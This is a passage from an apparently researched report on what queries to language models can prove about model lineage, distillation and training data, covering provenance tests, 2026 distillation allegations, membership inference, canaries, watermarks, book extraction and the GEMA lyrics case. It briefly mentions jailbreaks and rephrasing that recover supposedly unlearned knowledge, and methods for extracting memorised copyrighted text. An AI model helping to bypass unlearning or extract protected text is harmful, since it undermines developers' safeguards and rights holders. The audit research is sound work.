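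$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\right]$$

3. The auditor calculates the suspect's similarity to each control in the same way.
4. A z-test for each control checks whether the alleged parent's lead is too large to be chance. The alleged parent has to beat every control, at thresholds adjusted for the number of comparisons.

Suppose the suspect model matches the alleged parent on 60% of prompts and the closest control on 50%. Chance would produce a lead that large about 8% of the time with 100 prompts, but about four times in a million with 1,000.

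Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on more than 600 small models from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. When the researchers picked prompts on which known models tend to disagree, 500 prompts were enough for similar accuracy.

On the more varied of two collections of models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derived models found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of accusations that were correct from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts let the test detect weaker similarities, some of which had causes other than derivation. The choice of controls matters even more than the number of prompts. With only four controls picked at random from that collection, which included medical and coding models, fewer than 10% of accusations were correct.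 If all the controls are general chatbots, any two coding models will look suspiciously similar.

When two models agree, shared training data is the hardest cause to rule out. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this test on Pythia, a family of open research models. Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B-deduped were trained separately on nearly the same text, with duplicates removed for the second. The table gives each model's rate of agreement with Pythia-1.4B.

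| Model | Relation to Pythia-1.4B | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A general fine-tune | Derived | 82% |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | Separate run, similar data | 80% |
| A fine-tune on software documentation | Derived | 77% |
| Phi-2 | Unrelated, closest control | 65% |

One of Pythia-1.4B's real fine-tunes agreed with it less than the separate run did. The test would have classified the separate run and Pythia-1.4B as related, with a p-value of about 1 in 100,000. A control trained on the same data could prevent this error, but nobody else can train one if the developer keeps its data secret.

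### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a test based on the order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle this data, so two separate runs on the same text use different orders. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, so a model built from the parent should give slightly higher probabilities to the texts that the parent was trained on late.

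If $t_i$ is the position of text $x_i$ in the parent's training run, the test calculates

$$\rho = \text{Spearman}\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

Spearman's correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and averages 0 if they are unrelated. Using an independent model as the reference corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. This correction cuts the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

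The random shuffle makes the p-value trustworthy. A shuffle can put ten training texts in any of 3,628,800 equally likely orders. If the suspect has no connection with the parent's training run, the shuffle can't have affected how the suspect ranks those texts, so its ranking has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of matching the parent's order exactly. This is true whatever the texts are, and even if the suspect's developer trained on all ten of them in another random order. The auditor needs no control models or assumptions about how alike unrelated models usually are.

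Real correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. For $n$ texts, the auditor can convert the correlation into

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

which follows a known distribution if the models are independent. A correlation of 0.02 over 1,000 texts gives $t \approx 0.6$, and chance alone would exceed that about a quarter of the time. Over 100,000 texts, the same correlation gives $t \approx 6.3$, which chance would exceed about once in eight billion tries.

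The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another model family with public training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In the three cases with the weakest evidence, the model escaped detection only after fine-tuning had badly damaged its general ability to predict text. Six models with no connection to the Pythia runs all gave p-values above 0.1, as expected.

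The test also exposed a probable labelling mistake. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8B-deduped was trained on the data without duplicates. Its behaviour did not correlate with the order of that data but correlated very strongly with the order of the original data (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

Log-probabilities help but aren't essential. On one OLMo model, the researchers estimated each probability from a single sampled reply to each of 3 million prompts, and the p-value was still 0.00016. They estimated that testing a commercial API would cost about $180 at 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

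The main obstacle is that the auditor needs to know the order in which the parent model saw its training data, which most developers keep secret, even those that publish their weights. A developer can privately test a model it suspects was built from its own. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer could convince others by disclosing the order of some harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

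A tiny p-value shows that the suspect depends on the parent's training run, but not how. A model distilled from the parent's answers also depends on that run, and those answers carry faint traces of the training order. The researchers needed at least several hundred thousand tokens to look for these traces by matching phrases in generated text. A strong signal from a modest number of queries therefore probably means the models share weights, but the paper did not test distilled models.

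### Screening through an ordinary API

Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, studied a more limited auditor, who can't choose the prompts and hasn't planted a fingerprint in the parent model. They tested 182 model variants from six families by comparing the probabilities the models assign to whole sequences of text. When the API returned just one log-probability per token, the AUROC for identifying descendants of a known model was between 0.85 and 1.00. This was a hard test because the non-descendants came from the same family.

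However, the method couldn't identify which derivative an endpoint was serving or reconstruct how the derivatives were related, and an adversarial system prompt could defeat it. Without log-probabilities, the signal disappeared, although comparing the wording of replies could still work if the auditor knew the prompts. The need for log-probabilities is a serious restriction because fewer than a quarter of reachable OpenRouter endpoints return them.

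Kim and Lee conclude that such evidence is suitable for deciding which cases to investigate, but not as "enforcement-grade proof". They suggest that returning one log-probability per token would be a low-burden transparency standard. That seems right for screening, since it reveals far less about a provider's model than returning scores for many candidate tokens at each position.

Other researchers have made stronger assumptions to try to learn more about how models are related. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover the family tree that Kim and Lee could not. It assumes that the auditor can get log-probabilities for any chosen text and knows every task that developers might have used for fine-tuning. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that returns a set of likely relatives, with a statistical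 guarantee, instead of a single parent. Detecting a difference in similarity half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

A model whose developer wants to hide its origin is harder to trace than any in these experiments. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect model, but it assumes that nobody has adapted the model or its interface to detect the test prompts or alter the replies. Nikolić and colleagues also leave deliberate evasion out of their evaluation. The accuracy figures are therefore a good guide for tracking honest reuse, such as finding every model in a company that descends from a faulty one, but they are probably too optimistic when a developer is trying to evade detection.

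### What outputs can show about distillation

A distilled model need not share its teacher's weights, architecture or tokeniser. It can pick up only patterns that appear in the teacher's answers, sometimes including the teacher's name. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that users noticed Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes calling itself Claude, and describes this as a signal that Moonshot had trained it on Anthropic's data.

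The slip is some evidence that Claude's answers were in the training data, but it doesn't show how they got there. People post chatbot conversations on the web, and a developer who collects web pages for training will pick up many of them by accident. Training on those conversations could produce the same slip as training on the answers to millions of deliberate queries. A careful distiller can also delete the teacher's name from the answers before training on them, so a model that never makes the slip may still have been distilled.

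The ideal check would compare the model with one trained on the same web pages but without the collected answers. Only the developer could make that second model, as with the comparison model needed to check Moonshot's claim to have removed hacking data.

The teacher's owner could do better by making small random changes to the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, keeping a secret record of them, and later checking whether a suspect model reproduces them. Because the changes would be random, the owner could calculate how often an innocent model would match by chance, much as with a planted fingerprint. If the owner sent a particular change only to those accounts, a suspect model that reproduced it would be unlikely to have learned it from ordinary web pages.

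Sometimes there is no need to test a model for signs of distillation, because the people who distilled it have published what they did. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described collecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 examples for training a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Their account establishes the source of the training data far more firmly than any test of the finished model could.

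### The allegations of 2026

The best-known accusations rest mostly on account activity. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. (Its later allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded live customer requests to Claude is a separate matter.)

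Anthropic said it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, information from industry partners. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The announcement doesn't mention comparing Claude's outputs with those of the accused companies' models.

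This is a different kind of evidence from what a provenance test provides. If Anthropic's account is accurate, its logs are strong evidence that these companies collected Claude's answers, and the prompts suggest why they wanted them. But the logs can't show which answers the companies trained on or how much their models improved as a result, and outsiders can't inspect them. CyberScoop said in *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities* that it could not immediately reach the three companies for comment.

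In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of distilling American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, US officials accused the company of building it by distilling Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that AI researchers objected to the lack of evidence.

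In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), repeated the claim about K3 and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three developers Anthropic had named. The agencies described billions of tokens passing through proxies, cloud platforms and shared subscriptions, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

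At least one detail in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. The claim about K3 is possible, but Moonshot released K3 only a few weeks after Fable 5, so data from Fable 5 could presumably have affected only the later stages of K3's training.

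Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, denies that K3 is a distilled copy of existing models and credits its performance mainly to original architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). That doesn't quite answer the narrower accusation that Moonshot used some of Claude's answers in training. But 李 also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

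In July, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but called the practice widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET). After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) added that the advisory had provided no evidence.

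Fortune (2026) reported that the American company Thinking Machines also used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model.

How much distillation contributes is also in dispute. A US official quoted by AsiaOne said large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot may well have trained on Claude's answers and still owe most of K3's performance to its own work. Querying K3 won't show how much each factor contributed, but Moonshot's training records might.

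### How users traced Composer 2 to Kimi

A dispute over the coding tool Cursor had a much clearer outcome. On March 19, 2026, Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to VibecodeHQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, within a day of the launch a developer named Fynn noticed a model identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl" while debugging Cursor's API requests.

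Metadata revealed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and Cursor confirmed this after users pressed it for an explanation, as reported in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi, while Moonshot said that a commercial partnership authorised the use, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor later published its training method. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says that the company took Kimi's weights, trained them further on a large collection of code, and then applied reinforcement learning.

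If Cursor had used a neutral identifier, outsiders could still have compared Composer 2's replies with those of Kimi K2.5 and some unrelated coding models. But the comparison might have missed the connection because Cursor had trained Kimi K2.5 much further, and heavy retraining is one of the main causes of false negatives in Nikolić and colleagues' test.

Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to build the final model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, a different claim because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell which version is correct by querying Composer 2.

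## Can queries prove that particular data was used in training?

An author who suspects that a developer trained on their novel is in much the same position as a company that alleges distillation, because the developer holds the training records that would settle the question. Researchers use membership inference to try to determine from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data (a "member") or not (a "non-member").

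Training raises the probability a model assigns to the texts it trains on. But a model also assigns high probabilities to texts it has never seen if they are simple, repetitive or similar to something in its training data. Most disputes about membership inference are over how to tell these causes of high probability apart.

### From loss thresholds to likelihood ratios

Privacy researchers, who call these methods attacks, began with the loss, the average negative log-probability of a text's tokens. For a model $f$ and a text $x$ of $T$ tokens,

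$$\ell(f,x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_f(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The simplest attack classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. In practice this mostly picks out texts that are easy to predict. A nursery rhyme has a low loss whether or not the model trained on that copy of it, and a list of rare chemical names has a high one. Some attacks try to correct for this using the text alone, for example by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size. Another, called Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens.

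A reference model that didn't train on the text gives a better correction. Suppose the suspect model gives article A an average log-probability of −2.0 per token and article B −3.0, while the reference model gives them −2.0 and −3.2. B is the better candidate for training data because its log-probability is higher under the suspect model than under the reference, while A's is the same under both. A loss threshold would instead favour A, because it uses only the suspect model's scores.

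The full version of this idea is a likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\Pr(\ell(f,x) \mid \text{trained with } x)}{\Pr(\ell(f,x) \mid \text{trained without } x)}$$

An attacker can test whether a text was used in training by training many models with the text and many without it, then checking which group's losses on the text are closer to the suspect model's loss. This is too expensive to do with large language models, so attacks on them usually use a single reference model.

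All these attacks need log-probabilities for text that the auditor supplies. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents a newer attack that also needs them. It targets fine-tuned models and focuses on the tokens they predict wrongly.

### Near-chance results in 2024

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on the Pythia models, which EleutherAI had trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They took non-members from the Pile's own held-out test set, so members and non-members came from the same sources. No attack reached an AUROC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub code. Against the largest (12-billion-parameter) model, the loss attack scored 0.516 on Wikipedia articles and the reference attack scored 0.579.

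Attacks work poorly partly because a large model is trained on most texts only about once, among hundreds of billions of tokens. They worked better on models trained on the same data several times. Texts inside and outside the training set also overlap, which makes them harder to tell apart. In the average Wikipedia article outside the training set, 32.5% of the seven-token sequences appeared somewhere inside it.

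Earlier studies had reported much better scores, but Duan and colleagues suspected that this was because the non-members in those studies were newer than the members. A model trained in 2022 will predict the text of a 2023 article about a 2023 election poorly, and it will probably predict a 2016 article better even if it never trained on that article.

The same problem affects a later attack that needs only the model's text output. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give the model the first half of a document and ask it to write the rest, typically 50 times. They measure each attempt's coverage, which is the share of the real second half that it reproduces in runs of several words. If the real half has 200 words and an attempt contains one matching run of 12 words and another of 8, its coverage is 10%.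 High coverage, usually taken from the best attempt, suggests that the document was in the training data.

This attack had an AUROC of 0.83 on GPT-4o when the members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members were articles from after March 2024. On a harder set, which compared old and new versions of the same articles, the AUROC fell to 0.55. Two versions of one article are harder to tell apart for other reasons too, but the size of the drop suggests that the first test largely measured the articles' age. Hallinan and colleagues interpret the low scores of newer OpenAI models on the harder set as a sign of better privacy protection. The scores could equally mean that the models had trained on far more text, which would dilute each article's effect.

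The text-only attack did better on fine-tuning data. Its AUROC on the TÜLU models was between about 0.73 and 0.86, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for the best attacks using log-probabilities. Even here, the non-members came from different datasets, which the models' developers had considered and rejected, so differences in style may have made them easier to distinguish from members.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) compares members with non-members matched on several characteristics, and its best attack reaches an AUROC of 0.68.

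### A controlled experiment on OLMo 2

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided the problem of mismatched texts by choosing the members themselves. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the exact order in which the model saw it. The experiment had four steps:

1. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the StackExchange forums. The two documents in each pair were similar in source, length and how predictable the model found them.
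2. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data.
3. They re-ran the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for the 1-billion-parameter model, replacing 0.135% of the tokens with the chosen documents and leaving the rest of the data as it was.
4. They compared the result with the institute's own run, which had the same data in the same order but without those documents.

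The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the chosen document once. To make sure the documents were new, the researchers had searched all 8.3 tebibytes of earlier training data for matching passages of 40 words or more.

Training on a document once raised its log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token, making each token about 2.2% more probable. The chosen document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. With the institute's run as the reference, the attack distinguished members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.767. That is close to the best case for a reference attack, because no real auditor has an otherwise identical model trained without the documents in question.

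The attack had an AUROC of 0.767, but with the false positive rate held to 1%, it caught only 3.8% of the members. A small shift in scores across the whole population can raise the AUROC, but few members had a score that non-members almost never get. Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 documents, of which the developer used 20. At that false positive rate, the attack will wrongly flag about 100 documents and find, on average, less than one of the 20. The AUROC doesn't show this, so Banaei and colleagues want papers that make claims about individual documents to report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

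Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised the 3.8% to 8.8%. Some documents were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the original attack caught 52.0% of StackExchange posts, which are short and formulaic, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition also made papers easier to detect. At a 1% false positive rate, the test caught 6% of papers that appeared once in the training data, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These last figures are rough because each rests on about 100 pairs.

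The signal fades as training goes on. Documents that the model saw early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Teaching the model to follow instructions weakened the signal much less, and 89% of the average effect remained. But these results come from one small model, and larger models tend to memorise more.

### Adding up evidence from many documents

A publisher usually wants to know about its whole archive, and this is a much easier problem. Averaging over $n$ documents leaves the signal the same size but shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If $d$ is the average difference within a matched pair divided by its standard deviation, the number of pairs needed for 80% power at a 5% false positive rate is roughly

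$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64 + 0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

where 1.64 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution. In the OLMo 2 experiment $d$ was 0.71 with the best reference, so 13 pairs are enough.

| Reference model | AUROC for one document | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| None (best attack) | 0.566 | Not reported |
| OLMo 2 before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Separate run, same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
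| Same run without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) had already found the same pattern in the largest model it tested, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. On scientific papers from the Pile, the AUROC was 0.50 for single sentences, 0.53 for paragraphs, 0.70 for whole papers and 0.94 for collections of 500 papers. But the method used 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members to learn how to combine several scores, and an outsider testing a closed model may have no known members.

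Adding documents reduces random noise but not bias. If the suspect texts are easier for the model to predict than the comparison texts for some other reason, $d$ isn't zero even when the developer used none of them, and a larger collection makes the wrong answer look more certain. Banaei and colleagues measured this bias in a modified run where the model trained on many extra scientific papers. The extra training raised the log-probability of papers the model had not seen by 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 that a paper gained from being in the training data. When they compared 13 unseen papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

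### Why the false positive rate has no bound

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no improvement in these attacks will turn them into proof. The false positive rate here is the chance that the test would accuse the developer if it had trained the same model without the text:

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\left[\text{the test flags } x\right]$$

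where $D$ is the developer's training data. To measure this, somebody would have to train that other model, preferably many times. Outsiders don't have the data or the procedure, and couldn't afford the computing power if they did.

Auditors usually run the test on texts that the model can't have seen and count the false alarms, but this measures the false positive rate across those texts, not the rate for the particular text in question. For example, half of all models might predict a text $x$ unusually well even without training on it, while all models predict every other unseen text poorly. An auditor who checks a thousand other texts would then count no false alarms, even though the false positive rate for $x$ is 50%.

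Meeus and colleagues suggested choosing better comparison texts, such as scientific papers from the months just before and just after a model's cutoff date. This removes most of the difference in age, but it works only for texts from around that date. It can also miss papers that were used in training, because a developer whose data runs to February may have last downloaded scientific papers the year before. Then none of the suspected papers is in the training data, even if thousands of older ones are.

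Maini and colleagues proposed dataset inference, in which the owner compares published texts with similar ones kept private, such as an author's drafts. The comparison is fair only if each version was equally likely to be the one published, but a final version is usually more polished than a draft.

Dataset inference can fail even with a perfect draft, because other web pages repeat details from the published text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne, and that a developer removes every extract of the books from its training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites all use the published name. Dataset inference would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

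The OLMo 2 experiment doesn't refute this argument. Banaei and colleagues could build a trustworthy comparison only because they controlled the training run and assigned the documents by coin flip. The argument seems statistically sound to me for a closed model and a text that is already public, though a court may accept evidence without a bounded error rate. Zhang and colleagues still see membership inference as useful for choosing which texts to check with more demanding methods.

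### Canaries and other random choices

The objection no longer applies if the owner makes a random choice before publishing, as in the earlier example of a random string hidden in a web page. Researchers call such a string a canary. Suppose a publisher writes down 1,000 possible strings, draws one at random and puts it in a part of an article's code that browsers don't display. After the model is released, the publisher measures the log-probability of each of the 1,000 strings in that same place in the article and ranks them.

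If the model never trained on a copy of the article, the publisher had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing the string that ranks first. So if the published string comes first, the p-value is 0.001. In general, for a string drawn from $N$ candidates and ranked in the top $k$,

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

This holds for any model, including one that behaves strangely on the article, and nobody has to retrain anything.

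Using several canaries makes a false positive less likely because their probabilities multiply. If a publisher draws a separate string for each of three articles, the chance that all three rank in the top 10 of 1,000 by accident is 0.01³, or one in a million. Testing many models makes a false positive more likely. If a publisher checks one canary against 20 models that weren't trained on it, there is about a 2% chance that it ranks first in at least one of them.

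The bound holds only if the string is meaningless, so that no one discusses or imitates it, and the owner can show that the draw came first. As with planted fingerprints, the owner can show this by registering the list and the draw with a third party beforehand.

Canaries can't help with a text already in a training set, and a developer may strip hidden strings when it cleans its data. Judging by the OLMo 2 results, one canary on one page may also leave too weak a trace to detect, so an owner would do better to repeat it across many pages.

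The order of a dataset can serve the same purpose. Oren and colleagues tested this on benchmarks, which often circulate as a file of questions in an arbitrary order. A model that trained on the file may give a higher probability to the questions in that order than in any other. The auditor compares the published order with, for example, 999 random shuffles, and if the model gives the published order the highest probability, the p-value is again 0.001. This resembles the training-order test for descent from another model, but the auditor needs to know only the order of the file. The test fails if the order isn't arbitrary, because a model may give a higher probability to questions that run from easy to hard even if it has never seen them.

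A watermark spreads the random choice over a whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into green and red words, and the owner uses a language model to write or rephrase the text so that it contains slightly more green words than usual. A model that trains on enough of this text will also favour green words. If half the vocabulary is green, 1,000 words from a model that was not trained on the text should contain about 500 green ones. If each word's colour were independent of the others, 560 or more would occur by chance only about once in 12,000 tries.

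According to Zhang and colleagues, this works even when only 5% of the training text has the watermark. Almost no single owner could supply 5% of a pretraining dataset, though 5% of a fine-tuning dataset is far less text. Watermarks are therefore more useful to a developer who suspects a rival of distilling its model than to a novelist. Other people may also copy watermarked sentences, so a positive result shows that a developer trained on the watermarked text, but not that it took the text from the owner's site.

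### Getting the model to reproduce the text

Most authors planted nothing before publication. Their best hope is extraction, which means getting the model to write out a long passage of the original. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test. If the tester tries $|P|$ prompts and there are $|U|$ plausible continuations, all about equally likely beforehand, then

$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|P|}{|U|}$$

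A passage of 50 tokens with just two plausible choices for each token has about 10¹⁵ possible versions. The chance that a model would produce one particular version by luck in 1,000 prompts is about one in a trillion. In real text the number of plausible choices varies from token to token, and nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, but a lucky match to a long and distinctive passage is so unlikely that an exact count hardly matters.

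Under the same formula, some extractions prove nothing. If the prompt is "1 2 3 4", almost any model will continue with "5 6 7 8". If the prompt contains the passage being tested, the model may copy it. A tester using a commercial service should turn off web search, since the service could otherwise look the passage up. A good summary of a book is much weaker evidence than a reproduced page, because the model could have learned the plot from Wikipedia. Some authors who sued OpenAI relied on ChatGPT's summaries of their books.

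Extraction can recover whole books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests of four commercial models on a small set of books, in which the researchers usually gave the model a book's opening and tried to get the rest. They recovered two entire copyrighted books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most cases, though, the model reproduced at least part of the first chapter and then often drifted from the original. The researchers ran most experiments only once, so their results are a loose lower bound on what the models had memorised.

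Both books are famous, and many copies and quotations of them are online. The extraction leaves little doubt that the text was in the training data, but it doesn't show whether the developer got the text from a purchased copy, a pirate library or thousands of web pages. An obscure novel that appears once in the training data is much less likely to be extractable.

Looking only for exact matches also misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures the probability that a model reproduces the rest of a passage with at most a few changes. In its tests on Llama 2 models, one passage had zero probability of an exact continuation but a 0.863 probability of one within five edits. A tester who allows small changes should also count the near-matches as plausible continuations, but this barely weakens the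 evidence for long passages.

The methods differ in what they require from the API and from the owner of the text:

| Method | API access | What else the auditor needs | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Log-probabilities | Known non-members to set the threshold | No bound |
| Reference ratio | Log-probabilities | A similar model that didn't train on the text | No bound for closed models |
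| Dataset inference | Log-probabilities | Private texts that are truly comparable | No bound unless chance decided which to publish |
| N-gram coverage | Text only | Known non-members to set the threshold | No bound |
| Canary ranking | Log-probabilities | A string drawn at random before training | At most $k/N$ |
| Dataset order | Log-probabilities | A file whose order is arbitrary | Known from the shuffles |
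| Watermark | Text only | A secret key and a lot of marked text | Known from the key |
| Long extraction | Text only | A passage that the model has memorised | Negligible for long, distinctive text |

If an API returns log-probabilities only for the model's own replies, an auditor can't directly get the probability of a text they supply. A canary can sometimes work without log-probabilities. If a publisher gives each article a random nine-digit number and the model writes the right number within 100 attempts, the false positive rate is at most 100 in a billion. However, the model must memorise the number much more strongly to write it than to rank it above other numbers.

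### Reproduced lyrics in a Munich court

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, ChatGPT reproduced substantial parts of the lyrics almost word for word in response to prompts as simple as a request for a song's refrain. The court concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence.

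This is close to the statistical argument for extraction. A short question that names a song but quotes none of it has a vast number of possible answers, so the words must have come from the model. OpenAI argued that the output resulted from users' prompts, which it didn't control, but the court held the company responsible. Some replies also contained invented text, but the court decided that this didn't matter because the core of each song was still recognisable.

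Both sides in GEMA's case against OpenAI agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the case does not show that queries can prove a developer used particular data. The dispute was over whether the model contained a copy of the lyrics. PwC's *LG München* explains that the court decided this by comparing the lyrics in the training data with the model's output. If OpenAI had denied using the lyrics, the same output would have been strong evidence that they were somewhere in its data, but GEMA might still have needed OpenAI's records to show where they came from.

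OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported on July 31, 2026, that the appeal was still under way.

The same article reports that GEMA won a second case in the Munich Regional Court, against the music generator Suno over six songs. Here too the evidence went beyond the model's output, because Suno admitted during the case that it had used some of the music, including "Forever Young", while developing its model. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again treated a model as containing a copy if users can extract the original, which contradicts a British ruling in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. The Suno ruling was not yet final at the end of July.

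## Can queries confirm that data was left out of training?

If a developer says it never trained a model on a novel, one long passage of that novel in the model's replies can refute the claim, because a model will almost never produce a page of distinctive prose that it wasn't trained on. Failing to extract a passage is very weak evidence for the claim, since models usually can't reproduce a given page even when they were trained on it.

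Bayes' rule puts a number on this. If a membership test has power $w$ and false positive rate $\alpha$, a negative result multiplies the odds that the developer left the text out by

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1-w}$$

In the OLMo 2 experiment, the basic attack detected 3.8% of documents that the model was trained on once, at a 1% false positive rate. A negative result from that attack multiplies the odds that the developer's claim is true by 1.03, which raises 50% confidence to 50.7%. Pooling 13 pairs of documents gave 80% power at a 5% false positive rate. A negative result from that test multiplies the odds by 4.75 and raises 50% confidence to 83%.

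If a test finds no sign of the data, that is some evidence the data was left out of training, provided the test would probably have detected it otherwise. But to know how likely detection was, the auditor has to know how a model trained on the data would have behaved, and for a closed model only the developer can find that out.

### Misleading silence and misleading knowledge

A model may fail to reproduce a text for several reasons besides exclusion:

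- It trained on the text but didn't memorise it.
- A filter blocks matching passages before they reach the user.
- The developer trained the model to refuse such requests.
- The developer used unlearning, which alters a trained model to suppress particular knowledge.
- The tester's prompts were too weak. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites work that recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge with jailbreaks, or just by rephrasing the question.

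A model can also seem to know a text it never trained on. It may have trained on reviews and paraphrases of the text, or inferred a fact from related ones. It may also have trained on synthetic data written by another model that had trained on the original. A model can also learn from the small amounts of text that filtering misses. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from fragments quoted in English documents.

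Whether queries can refute a claim that data was left out depends on how the developer words it. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, one classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the relevant documents. At that rate, if a training set held a million such documents, 20,000 would get through. If the model reproduced a passage from one of them verbatim, that would refute "our data contained no such text", but "we filtered our data" would still be true. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of that model's pretraining data. If Beam produced someone's private phone number, that would show that the scrubbing had missed something, which is a much smaller failure than not scrubbing at all.

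### Copyrighted and opted-out works

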